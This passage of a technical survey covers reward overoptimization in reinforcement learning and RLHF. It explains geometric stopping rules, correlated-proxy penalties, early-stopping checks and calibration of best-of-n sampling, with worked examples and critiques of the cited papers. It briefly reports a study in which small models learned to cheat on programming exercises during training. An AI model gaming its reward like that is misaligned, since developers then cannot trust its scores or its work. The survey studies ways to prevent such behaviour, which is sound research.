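A true-reward constraint is the better choice when a program can score every output with little compute but the score is too sparse to learn from alone, as in games and robot simulators. It also works well when the proxy's usefulness changes during a run, because the multiplier, unlike a fixed cap, can adjust.

A cap is better when each label takes an expert's time and the proxy point is stable enough to reuse. A new base model or training method can move that point, so the amount of expert time a cap saves depends on how often the developer has to locate the point again.

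A learned constraint like the one in Safe RLHF suits a requirement that people can label consistently, provided the developer can pay for new labels as the model changes. Safe RLHF's crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety labels only 66.5% of the time. With only one round of labels, the developer can't check later whether the policy has learned to exploit the cost model's errors.

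## Can a safe stopping point be proved in advance?

The caps and floors described so far require someone to measure the true reward at points during training. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that needs no such measurements. Instead, the developer supplies in advance a bound on how much the proxy differs from the true reward. If the bound is correct, the true reward cannot have fallen by the time the rule ends training.

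### Policies as points in a polytope

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy takes each action in each state. Later steps count for less, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, P(s_k = s,\ a_k = a)$$

Multiplying each entry of a policy's occupancy measure by the reward for that state and action, then adding the results, gives the policy's expected total reward. Expected reward is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure, even in environments where it depends on the policy's action probabilities in a complicated way.

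With finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures of all possible policies fill a polytope, which is a polygon generalized to any number of dimensions. Its corners correspond to policies that never randomize. Training reaches a face of the polytope when the policy stops taking some action altogether.

Suppose a model receives two prompts equally often and answers each with A or B. Let x be its probability of answering A to the first prompt and y its probability of answering A to the second. The possible policies then fill a square. Distances between occupancy measures are proportional to distances in this square, so we can do the geometry in the square. Suppose also that the average proxy reward is 0.8x + 0.6y, which rises fastest in the direction (0.8, 0.6).

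Some differences between reward functions don't affect how they rank policies. For example, adding 5 points to both answers to the first prompt raises every policy's reward equally. Karwowski and colleagues remove such differences by projecting each reward function onto the directions in which policies can actually vary. The *projected angle* is the angle between the two projected rewards. It is 0° when the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically, and 180° when they rank them in opposite orders.

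### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Suppose the base model is at x = 0.6 and y = 0.1, and training follows *steepest ascent*, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Suppose also that the average true reward is 0.92x − 0.39y, which is at 60° to the proxy.

| Stretch of training | Change in proxy reward | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the square, to x = 1 and y = 0.4 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
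| Along the edge, to x = 1 and y = 1 | +0.36 | −0.24 |

Inside the square, training moves straight along the proxy's direction, which raises any true reward whose direction is less than 90° from the proxy's. The model improves on the first prompt more than it worsens on the second. At the edge, x cannot rise further, so training turns and raises only y. The model then keeps getting worse on the second prompt without improving on the first, and nearly all the gain disappears.

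The true reward can fall at a face only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face (37° here). In a larger environment, the training path hits many faces and turns at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along a path of steepest ascent. The path therefore turns further from the proxy's direction as training continues, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely later on.

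They expect most training algorithms to roughly follow steepest ascent. This is uncertain for language models, because training adjusts a network's parameters and may take a different route through the polytope. The stopping rule works whichever route training takes.

### The stopping rule

Let t be an upper bound on the projected angle, between 0° and 90°. Before each step, divide the proxy's gain by the distance the occupancy measure would move. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

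$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(t)\, \lVert M R_1 \rVert$$

Here J₁ is the expected proxy reward, R₁ is the proxy reward function and M is the projection. The right side contains the length of the projected proxy reward, which is the fastest rate at which J₁ can rise. Training therefore ends when J₁ rises at less than sin t times that rate.

For the proof, let a be the angle between the next step and the proxy's direction, so that the proxy rises at cos a times its fastest rate. The true reward's direction is within an angle t of the proxy's, so its angle to the step is at most a + t. If a + t is 90° or less, the step cannot lower the true reward. If a + t exceeds 90°, the step would lower at least one reward that the bound allows, the one found by tilting the proxy's direction by t directly away from the step. The stopping condition, cos a <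 sin t, holds exactly when a + t exceeds 90°.

In the example, the fastest rate is 1. With a bound of 60°, the threshold is 0.87. The proxy rises at a rate of 1 inside the square but only 0.6 along the edge, so training stops when it reaches the edge, where the true reward peaks. With a bound of 30°, the threshold is 0.5 and training continues to the corner. Continuing is safe if the bound is right, because no reward within 30° of the proxy falls along this edge.

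Anyone implementing the rule should use this inequality, because the loop condition in the paper's pseudocode is reversed.

Karwowski and colleagues also state that, if the proxy's rate of gain keeps falling, the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any policy on the path. This is true in the example but not for every such path. Suppose the bound is 30°, and training moves one unit 50° to the right of the proxy's direction, then one unit 70° to the left. The rule stops after the first unit, when the smallest gain among the allowed rewards is 0.17. After the second unit, it would have been 0.77. The rule does guarantee that no allowed reward has fallen at any step.

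### Tests in small environments

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in grids up to 14 squares wide, grids with a cliff, decision trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. In each environment, they drew two random reward functions, used the first as the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing the two in different proportions. They then trained policies at increasing optimization strength.

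The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. These cases used random mixtures, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate for proxies that people design. Wider angles were associated with larger falls and earlier peaks, as expected from the geometry. The number of states made no clear difference.

With the stopping rule, the true reward never fell, which confirms the mathematics. But the experimenters had created both the proxy and the true reward, so they could calculate the angle between them, while a developer would have to estimate it.

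Stopping early gave this protection but lost a lot of true reward. The table shows the percentage lost for one of the two training methods. The other method gave nearly the same results.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Loss in the worst quarter of cases | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42% | 71% or more | 4% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 37% | 68% or more | 60% |
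| Ordinary grid | 31% | 22% | 54% or more | 20% |
| Decision tree | 21% | 9% | 39% or more | 45% |
| Random environment | 10% | 0.1% | 14% or more | 42% |

Even where overoptimization occurred, stopping early often lost more true reward than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to the cases where true reward fell. On that line, the rule saves as much as it loses only when the fall is about a fifth of the range of possible true rewards. This is a rough estimate, because the line explains just 23% of the variation. The rule lost less when the angle was small. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

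### Why the rule stops so early

The rule ends training if a step would lower any true reward that the bound allows. In the two-prompt example, 0.92x − 0.39y and −0.12x + 0.99y are both 60° from the proxy. If the second is the true reward, it rises by 0.25 inside the square and by a further 0.60 along the edge. Stopping at the edge avoids a loss of 0.24 if the first is the true reward but gives up the gain of 0.60 if the second is, and the proxy alone isn't enough to tell which case applies.

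The rule's caution grows more extreme in higher dimensions. Suppose every reward at exactly 60° from the proxy is equally likely to be the true one. A step at the same angle to the proxy as the one along the edge has a 50% chance of lowering the true reward in two dimensions, an 11% chance in ten, and about a three-in-a-million chance in a hundred, but the rule stops training in all three cases.

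Real errors may be less evenly spread. If a reward model overrates length, its error lies in a direction that training is likely to follow, so a fall is more probable than this calculation suggests. The calculation does show why a rule based only on the angle has to give up so much. The angle measures the size of the proxy's error, and the rule doesn't use the error's direction.

### Estimating the angle with true labels

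The developer needs true labels to set the bound. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments, using sampling methods from *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023). STARC is a family of distances between reward functions that includes the projected angle. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for the two rewards to lead to similar results in the worst case.

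Sampling can badly overestimate the distance. Skalse and colleagues compared several rewards for a simulated robot arm, one of which was equivalent to the true reward. The correct distance for that reward was 0, but the estimate was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2, or an angle of about 53°. They think this happened because the calculation adds absolute values, so random errors accumulate instead of canceling. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, but an overestimate this large would make a stopping rule end training early even with a perfect proxy.

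Labels collected only on ordinary outputs can cause the opposite error. The projected angle gives every state and action equal weight, however rarely the base model reaches it. Suppose the proxy is exactly right on half of all possible outputs and unrelated to the true reward on the other half, with the same spread of scores in both. The angle is then 60°. If the base model almost never produces the second half, an angle estimated from labels on its outputs would be near 0°.

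A commenter on the researchers' blog post, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this is the central problem. Under British rule in India, a bounty on dead snakes matched the aim of having fewer snakes while people hunted wild ones, but failed completely once people began farming snakes. One of the researchers agreed that two rewards can look close on familiar behavior but be far apart by the paper's measure, and that many of the numbers the method needs are hard to approximate.

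Underestimating the angle removes the guarantee. If the developer in the two-prompt example believes the angle is at most 30° when it is 60°, training continues to the corner, as it would with no stopping rule, and the true reward ends up only 0.01 above its starting value. Overestimating the angle can only make training stop too soon.

### Refining the proxy instead of stopping

True labels can also let training continue. In an appendix, Karwowski and colleagues describe an iterative version of the method:

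1. Start with any proxy and a bound of 90°.
2. Before each step, check the stopping rule.
3. If the rule says to stop, collect true labels and use them to produce a better proxy and a smaller bound. Repeat until the next step is safe.
4. Take the step and return to the check.

In the two-prompt example, training pauses at the edge of the square. Suppose new labels show that people prefer answer B for the second prompt, and the revised proxy closely matches the true reward. When training resumes, it lowers y from 0.4 to 0. This raises the total gain in true reward to 0.41, the most any policy can achieve, compared with 0.25 if the developer had stopped permanently at the edge.

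Karwowski and colleagues prove that this procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward if every bound is correct and the bounds shrink towards zero as labels accumulate. It needs only finitely many rounds of labeling because the polytope has finitely many faces, so there is some angle below which the proxy is accurate enough on all of them. They don't establish how many labels a round takes, and they did not test the procedure.

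*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes how, in ordinary repeated RLHF, the policy first moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and the reward model then learns from that policy's outputs. By the time the reward model corrects its error, the policy has already shifted. The paper's remedy is to penalize overrated responses during policy training, using a correction estimated from how the reward model's predictions change between updates. The iterative stopping rule would instead avoid the shift by improving the proxy before the risky step, but this requires a reliable bound on the angle.

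### Versions for larger models

Occupancy measures are hard to obtain for language models because the states are all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating occupancy measures from sampled runs but warn that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates. Their exact projection takes too much computation for environments with many states.

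Even with perfect estimates, Euclidean distance between output probabilities is a poor measure of change for a language model. A model that switches from a million equally likely essays to a million entirely different ones moves only 0.0014, while a model that goes from answering "yes" half the time to always answering "yes" moves 0.71.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) avoid both problems by weighting each state and action by how often the base policy reaches it. They replace the angle with r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the base policy's behavior, and the distance with the χ² divergence. This divergence is the average of (p − 1)² over the same behavior, where p is the trained policy's probability of a state and action divided by the base policy's.

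For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, the occupancy measure is the distribution of responses, and the models supply the probabilities. This no longer holds for agents that act over many turns, because a small change in one action can lead to very different situations later. For these agents, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the trained policy's behavior from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratio p.

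Weighting errors by the base policy makes errors on common outputs count more. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example in which the proxy's largest error is on an output the base model already produces often. Even a search over a narrow family of policies lowered the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04. The projected angle gives that error no more weight than an error on an output the model almost never produces.

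Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, developed this approach further. Let g be the proxy's gain over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under that policy. The true reward's gain, measured in its own standard deviations, is then at least

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

The second square root measures how far the policy has moved in directions that do not raise the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues had proposed an objective of the same form for choosing among all policies, not just those on one training path.

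The formula applies to the earlier one-proxy example, where scores are normally distributed and the true reward peaks at an average proxy reward of 2. The correlation in that example is 0.94, and the χ² divergence is e^{m²} − 1 when the average proxy reward is m. The guaranteed gain is largest at an average of about 1.2. Stopping there would keep 84% of the available gain in true reward, a much smaller loss than in most of the small environments. If the developer assumed a correlation of 0.8 to be safe, the stopping point would move to about 0.75, and stopping there would keep 61% of the gain.

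Both groups use their formulas as penalties during training instead of as stopping rules. Laidlaw and colleagues tested theirs in a simulation of giving insulin to diabetic patients, where the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin. Training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward from the base policy's −72,600 to −599,000, while the occupancy penalty raised it to −47,600. A penalty on individual actions gave −74,800, slightly worse than the base policy. In their language-model test, the true reward was 16.94 with the χ² penalty, 16.81 with the usual KL penalty, and 9.16 with unrestricted training. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. For each method, they report the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, so choosing it took measurements that the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

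Liu and colleagues compared their method with Laidlaw's in five environments, including one with a 70-million-parameter language model as the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. Liu's policies had better worst-case rewards, which the method optimizes, and competitive true rewards. They know of no principled way to choose r, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for the language model. Because they didn't set r by measuring the correlation, the guarantee may not cover the actual true reward.

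Measuring r with true labels would help, but rare outputs can make the measurement misleading. Suppose that in the one-proxy example, one base-model output in a million has an average proxy score and a true reward of −1,000. This lowers the correlation from 0.94 to about 0.69, but a sample of 1,000 labels would include no such output 99.9% of the time. If the base policy never produces some output, the formula gives no guarantee for a policy that does.

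## How can measured true rewards tell training or sampling when to stop?

A stopping rule based on a bound set in advance has to assume the worst about the proxy's errors. A developer who can measure the true reward from time to time can instead watch for it to fall, then go back to the best model so far and stop. Labeled outputs can also show, before the true reward falls, whether its peak is still ahead.

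### Stopping after repeated declines

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a stopping rule for cloud platforms where many customers' training runs share processors. The platform tests each model at regular intervals on a benchmark, which stands in for the true reward. If the score falls k times in a row, the platform ends the run and keeps the checkpoint (saved copy of the model) with the highest score.

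Suppose k is 2 and the scores are 0.50, 0.58, 0.63, 0.61, 0.62, 0.60 and 0.57. The fall to 0.61 sets the counter to 1, but the rise to 0.62 resets it. The score then falls twice in a row, so the run ends at 0.57 and the platform keeps the model that scored 0.63.

Most early stopping compares each score with the best so far. *Don't stop me now* (2026) defines this standard version, which ends training when a set number of checks (the patience) pass without a new best score. With a patience of 2, the example run would end at 0.62, two checks sooner. EvalStop's comparison with the previous score can also miss a gradual decline. If the score repeatedly drops by 0.03 and then recovers by 0.01, it falls overall, but the counter never reaches 2.

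Ending a run early saves computation and labels, but it doesn't produce a better model than finishing the run and then picking the best checkpoint, as long as the true-reward checks continue throughout the run.

### How well the rule worked in simulation

Zhang and colleagues wrote a simulator instead of training models. It generated 200 training jobs, 80% of them RLHF runs, on 64 processors, and they repeated the simulation with five random seeds. They assumed that 60% of the RLHF runs would overoptimize, with a benchmark score that peaked 55–75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other 40%, the score kept rising apart from random noise. The stopping rules had no access to which kind of run each one was.

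In the table, precision is the share of stopped runs that were overoptimizing, and recall is the share of overoptimizing runs that the rule stopped. The false positive rate is the share of non-overoptimizing runs that the rule stopped.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% of its length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 31.7% |
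| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 3.2% |
| EvalStop, k = 2 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 9.9% |

The false positive rates look too low. A rule that stops every RLHF run stops all the healthy ones, so its false positive rate among them should be 100%, but the rate given is 64.5%. The calculation apparently includes jobs that don't use RLHF. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, EvalStop's rate would be about 2.3%.

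The choice of k strongly affects how many jobs the rule stops. With k = 1, it stopped 127 jobs, although only about 92 were overoptimizing. It stopped 93 with k = 2, 57 with k = 3 and 2 with k = 4. The simulator checked RLHF runs after every 15% of training, so a run that peaked late usually ended before the score could fall four times in a row.

More frequent checks catch the decline sooner. Checking every 5% of the run saved 24.1% of the planned computation, compared with 9.9% for every 15% and 0.7% for every 30%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the interval affected precision, but checking more often could reduce it. A fall of 0.2 spread evenly over the last 35% of a run is about 0.09 between checks 15% apart, but only about 0.03 between checks 5% apart, and noise can easily hide a change that small or be mistaken for one.

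They did vary the noise at the standard interval. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the rule made no mistakes. At 0.05, precision was 91.3% and recall was 88.9%. At 0.12, precision fell to 81.1% and recall to 69.6%.

All these figures depend on the assumed curves. Every simulated RLHF run either peaked once or kept improving, so counting declines was bound to work well when there was little noise. The loss-based rule could not have worked well, because the simulator made the training loss level off at about the same time in both kinds of run. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is replaying the rule on records of real training.

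Early stopping has helped in real RLHF runs that used a trigger other than measured true rewards. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes Llama2-7B runs that stopped when an automatic detector found signs of reward hacking. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting models did better than models from ordinary training, with or without a KL penalty. This supports stopping early, but it doesn't test whether a few true labels can show when to stop.

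### Calibrating best-of-n once

In training, the model changes between checks, so each check needs new labels. Best-of-n sampling always draws from the same base model, so one set of labeled responses is enough to estimate the true reward for many values of n. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues use this fact in HedgeTune, a method from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

The method replaces each response's proxy reward with its percentile u, the share of base-model responses that score lower. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at that percentile. The best of n responses is at percentile u with probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the average true reward of best-of-n is

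$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n\,u^{n-1}\, du$$

HedgeTune treats n as a continuous number and looks for the point where the slope of V is zero:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\, du = 0$$

In practice, a developer follows four steps:

1. Draw responses from the base model and record the proxy reward and the true reward of each.
2. Convert the proxy rewards to percentiles.
3. Estimate the integral for different values of n, and use a standard root-finding method to locate the value that makes it zero.
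4. Round that value to a whole number.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with a true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its highest value is 1. Responses at about the 92nd percentile are best, and those at the very top are worthless. The average true reward is 0.19 for a single response and 0.32 for the best of 80. This average is rising at n = 1 and falling at n = 80, so it peaks somewhere between them. Repeatedly halving the interval places the peak at n = 12.5, and both 12 and 13 samples give an average true reward of 0.68.

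HedgeTune can also tune two related sampling methods. *Soft best-of-n* draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities that favor higher proxy rewards. Adjusting how strongly it favors them lets a developer keep a large n without always choosing the top-scoring response. *Best-of-Poisson* draws a random number of responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. When proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, it closely approximates an exponential tilt, and its KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than the tilt's for the same average proxy reward.

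### When there is only one peak

Root-finding is reliable only if there is one root. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as optimization gets stronger, the true reward has at most one interior extremum (a peak or a trough). It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem covers best-of-n, best-of-Poisson and exponential tilts.

They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose responses between the 50th and 80th percentiles have a true reward of 1, as do those in the top 0.1%, and all others have a true reward of 0. The average true reward is then

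$$V(n) = 0.8^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n$$

This rises from 0.30 for one response to 0.39 for the best of two, falls to 0.03 by n = 25, and climbs again to 0.63 by n = 1,000, so it has both a peak and a trough. The published proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with the optimization strength.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for best-of-n: V(n) can't have more turning points than Q(u). So if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy percentile increases, V has a single peak, and the first n at which another sample doesn't help is the best n overall.

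However, a peak in Q doesn't guarantee a peak in V. If Q rises linearly from 0 to 1 at the 30th percentile and then falls linearly back to 0, a single response has an average true reward of 0.50, while the best of two averages 0.43. In that case, any selection by the proxy lowers the average true reward.

Mixing different kinds of prompts can create extra peaks. If the best n is small for easy prompts and large for hard ones, the overall average may rise and fall twice. Gui and colleagues recommend examining groups of prompts separately when this happens, which requires enough labels for each group.

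### The calibration experiments

Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, written by a small language model. They used a reward model's scores as the true reward and created a flawed proxy by reversing its relationship to the true reward among the highest-scoring summaries. HedgeTune found where the true reward peaked for best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. When the flaw affected only the top 5% of summaries, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples onward.

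A larger experiment used proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold reward model, some with a quarter of the labels randomized. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Overoptimization was worse with noisy labels and with less training data. When it occurred, choosing the right setting avoided most of the loss. For some proxies, the true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was to take a single response with no selection.

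The gold reward model scored every response, so the larger experiment used about 10 million gold scores. With that much data, the peak is visible on a plot of true reward against n. The experiments show that tuning works when the curve is known almost exactly, but they provide little evidence about how well tuning works with a few hundred human labels.

A related method worked with far fewer labels on an easier problem. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, chose the weights on a model and a proxy using 200 multiple-choice science questions with known answers, then tested them on 4,041 others. They describe HedgeTune as essentially a special case of their method, in which the model's weight is fixed and the proxy's weight can't be negative. In that case, the proxy's weight dropped to zero once its accuracy fell to about 40%, roughly the level of guessing. Finding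 a flaw that appears only in the highest-scoring 1% of written responses would be much harder, because here each question had at most five possible answers and the researchers controlled the proxy's error rate.

Gui and colleagues provide a better test on held-out data. They used 32 responses per prompt from four language models, on five tasks where a program or answer key could check correctness. Thirteen reward models scored the responses, which gave 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, they used half of the prompts to decide whether to limit n and at what value, and the other half to test that decision.

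The limits raised the share of correct answers by 0.85 percentage points on average compared with always taking the best of 32 responses, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 1.68. Nearly all the benefit came from a 9.2-point gain in six code-generation combinations where the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average.

A calibrated limit applies only to the setup that produced it. Gui and colleagues had one reward model, Tulu-3 8B, score the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, using different input formats. When the reward model received both question and answer, correctness peaked at n = 64 and did not reliably decline. When it received only the answer, correctness peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256. Hiding the question while keeping the usual conversation format did not cause a reliable decline, so the change in format may have caused the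 drop. A developer who changes the prompt template should therefore repeat the calibration.

### The slope of the true reward is a covariance

For an exponential tilt, the peak has an especially simple description. Write T for the true reward of a response, r for its proxy reward and m for the strength of the tilt. Increasing m slightly raises the probability of responses with above-average proxy rewards and lowers the others:

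$$\frac{d}{dm}\,\pi_m(y) = \pi_m(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_m}[r]\bigr)$$

Multiplying both sides by the true reward and adding over all responses gives

$$\frac{d}{dm}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_m}[T] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_m}[T\,r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_m}[T]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_m}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_m}(T, r)$$

The slope of the true reward is therefore its covariance with the proxy among the current policy's outputs. A little more optimization helps when this covariance is positive, meaning that responses with higher proxy rewards also tend to be better, and hurts when it is negative. At a peak, the covariance passes through zero from positive to negative.

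The same calculation for the proxy gives its variance, which is never negative. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the identity to show when a proxy can keep rising while the true value stalls or falls. HedgeTune's condition for best-of-n also uses a covariance between the true reward and the logarithm of the proxy percentile among the selected responses.

In the earlier normal-distribution example, the proxy rewards have mean m and variance 1, and the true reward is r − r²/4. The covariance of r with itself is 1, and the covariance of r² with r is 2m, so

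$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_m}(T, r) = 1 - \frac{2m}{4} = 1 - \frac{m}{2}$$

The covariance is 1 at the base model, 0 at the proxy point of m = 2, and −0.5 at m = 3.

### Testing a single checkpoint

A developer can use this identity by sampling responses from the current checkpoint, recording their proxy rewards and collecting a true label for each. Suppose four responses have proxy rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and true labels of 6, 8, 7 and 3. For each response, the developer subtracts the average proxy reward from its proxy reward and the average true label from its true label, then multiplies the two differences. The products are 0, −1, 0.5 and −4.5, which average −1.25. This negative average suggests that further training on the proxy would lower the true reward, mainly because the response with the highest proxy reward has the lowest true label.

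Four labels are too few to trust, but a modest number can be enough. In the normal-distribution example, with exact labels, the true covariance at m = 1 is 0.5, and an estimate from 100 responses has a standard error of about 0.11. The estimate would therefore almost certainly indicate more training. At m = 3, it would indicate just as clearly that training should not continue. At m = 1.8, the covariance is only 0.1 and the standard error is 0.08, so 100 responses may not settle the question. Stopping there would forgo only 0.01 of true reward.

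Counting declines needs at least two checkpoints, and the later one must be past the peak. The covariance test needs only one checkpoint and can indicate that the peak is near before training reaches it. It also works regardless of how training reached the current policy, because any policy can serve as the starting point for a further tilt.

The test has to compare responses to the same prompt, because training shifts probability between those responses and not between prompts. If easy prompts get high proxy and true rewards, the covariance over all responses can be positive even when, within each prompt, the response with the higher proxy reward usually has the lower true reward. Labeling two responses per prompt avoids this problem. For each pair, the developer multiplies the difference in proxy reward by the difference in true reward and halves the result. With proxy rewards of 5 and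 3 and true rewards of 6 and 7, that gives 2 × (−1)/2 = −1. The average over many prompts estimates the covariance within prompts.

A positive covariance shows that tilting further can raise the true reward, but not how far to tilt. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026) proves that a positive covariance guarantees an improvement only if the further tilt is small enough. In the normal-distribution example, tilting further from m = 1 raises the true reward only if the tilt stops short of m = 3.

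*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives an exact formula for the gain in true reward from a larger step. The gain equals the covariance between the true reward and the ratio of each response's new probability to its current one. A developer could estimate this covariance from labels already collected, but a large step puts most of the weight on a few high-scoring responses, which makes the estimate unreliable.

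With several proxies, the same labels can help adjust every cap at once, because each proxy's covariance with the true reward is the slope of the expected true reward with respect to that proxy's multiplier. In the earlier example with two correlated proxies, the true reward peaks at A = 2 and B = 1. Training on A alone does best at A = 1.71, where B is 1.37. A's covariance with the true reward is zero there, which would suggest stopping, but B's is −0.26, so giving B a negative multiplier would raise the true reward further.

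The identity describes an ideal tilt, but a real update to a neural network can change behavior in other ways. For example, training on one kind of prompt may affect answers to another. Khalaf and colleagues used the covariance condition to tune sampling from a fixed model, so it is still unclear how well the condition predicts the results of the next stretch of reinforcement learning.

### When the true reward does not rise and then fall

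Gui and colleagues found a statistically clear rise and fall in only one of their 65 combinations. Correctness under the reward model Eurus-RM-7B peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. With three other reward models, correctness on the same coding task was highest for a single response. In such cases, a developer could detect the problem before any optimization by running a covariance test on the base model, but only afterwards by waiting for declines.

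The true reward can also level off. *ViCo* (2026) describes a model trained to write code that reproduces charts. When training continued for 2,000 steps, twice the usual length, the score from an independent GPT-4o judge slipped only from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500. On a plateau, noise will eventually trigger a rule that stops training when the score declines. If the true reward is constant and the errors are independent, any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of falling twice in a row. Stopping there does harm only if the true reward would have risen again later.

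Late recoveries are a bigger problem. In some of Khalaf and colleagues' larger tests, the true reward fell or stayed flat as n increased, then rose suddenly at high n. They call this "reward grokking" and leave its cause to future work. In the example with two good bands of responses, a rule that stops at the first decline would stop at n = 2, where the true reward is 0.39, and miss the 0.63 available at n = 1,000. The covariance test would stop there too, because it measures only the local slope.

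A model's behavior can also change direction more than once during reinforcement learning. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports on two small models that could cheat on programming exercises. They first tried to cheat and mostly failed, then turned to solving the problems honestly, and after about 25 steps found a way of cheating that worked. Stopping training during the early failures would have prevented the honest phase, and stopping too late would have let the successful cheating take over.

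In ordinary supervised learning, performance on new data can also get worse and then improve again as training continues, a pattern known as double descent. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) warns that stopping after a short period without improvement can miss a second, higher peak in accuracy. *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) therefore counts early stopping as beneficial only if the error at its first minimum is lower than the error after unlimited training. In these cases, performance drops because the model fits the training data too closely, so the results don't show how often performance recovers when a model optimizes a flawed proxy.

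Raising k helps only with brief dips. For best-of-n, a developer can look for a later peak by calculating the true reward for every n up to the size of the labeled pool, which doesn't require generating anything new. For training, the developer has to continue at least one run past the apparent peak, checking the true reward along the way and saving the best checkpoint. If the true reward keeps falling, the developer can more confidently stop later runs of the same kind after a few declines. If it recovers, the developer has to decide whether the second peak is high enough to justify the extra training and labels.

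## How many true labels does a safe limit need?

Sixteen labels per model can be enough to notice that a cap is far too high, but choosing between two nearly equal caps can take thousands. Ruling out rare, severe failures takes hundreds of labels even if nobody finds a failure, and more if the developer repeats the check during training.

### Telling two caps apart

Suppose a developer trains one model at each of two caps and wants to know which model has the higher average true reward. Let D be the real difference between the two averages, and let individual labels have a standard deviation of 1, including disagreement between raters. With n labels per model, the measured difference has a standard error of √(2/n).

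A common standard allows a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there and asks for an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The 5% limit means counting only measured differences above 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the real difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting D equal to 2.80√(2/n) gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2}{D^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{D^2}$$

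labels per model. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a more general formula that reduces to this one when the developer has no useful proxy scores.

In the normal-distribution example, the true reward peaks at a cap of 2. The table shows how many true labels it takes to tell other caps from that one.

| Cap compared with 2 | Loss in true reward | Labels per model |
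|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.25 | About 250 |
| 1.6 | 0.04 | About 9,800 |
| 1.8 | 0.01 | About 157,000 |

The loss shrinks with the square of the cap's error, so halving the error takes 16 times as many labels. But the small losses hardly matter. A cap of 1.6 keeps 96% of the available gain, so a developer who can't distinguish it from a cap of 2 after a few hundred labels can use 1.6.

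The earlier cost estimates assumed 100 labels per evaluation. With that many, we can reliably detect a difference of about 0.40, which is enough to distinguish a cap of 2 from a cap of 3.3, but not from a cap of 3. Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number of labels needed, because some prompts are harder than others. If the two models' labels on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the comparison needs half as many.

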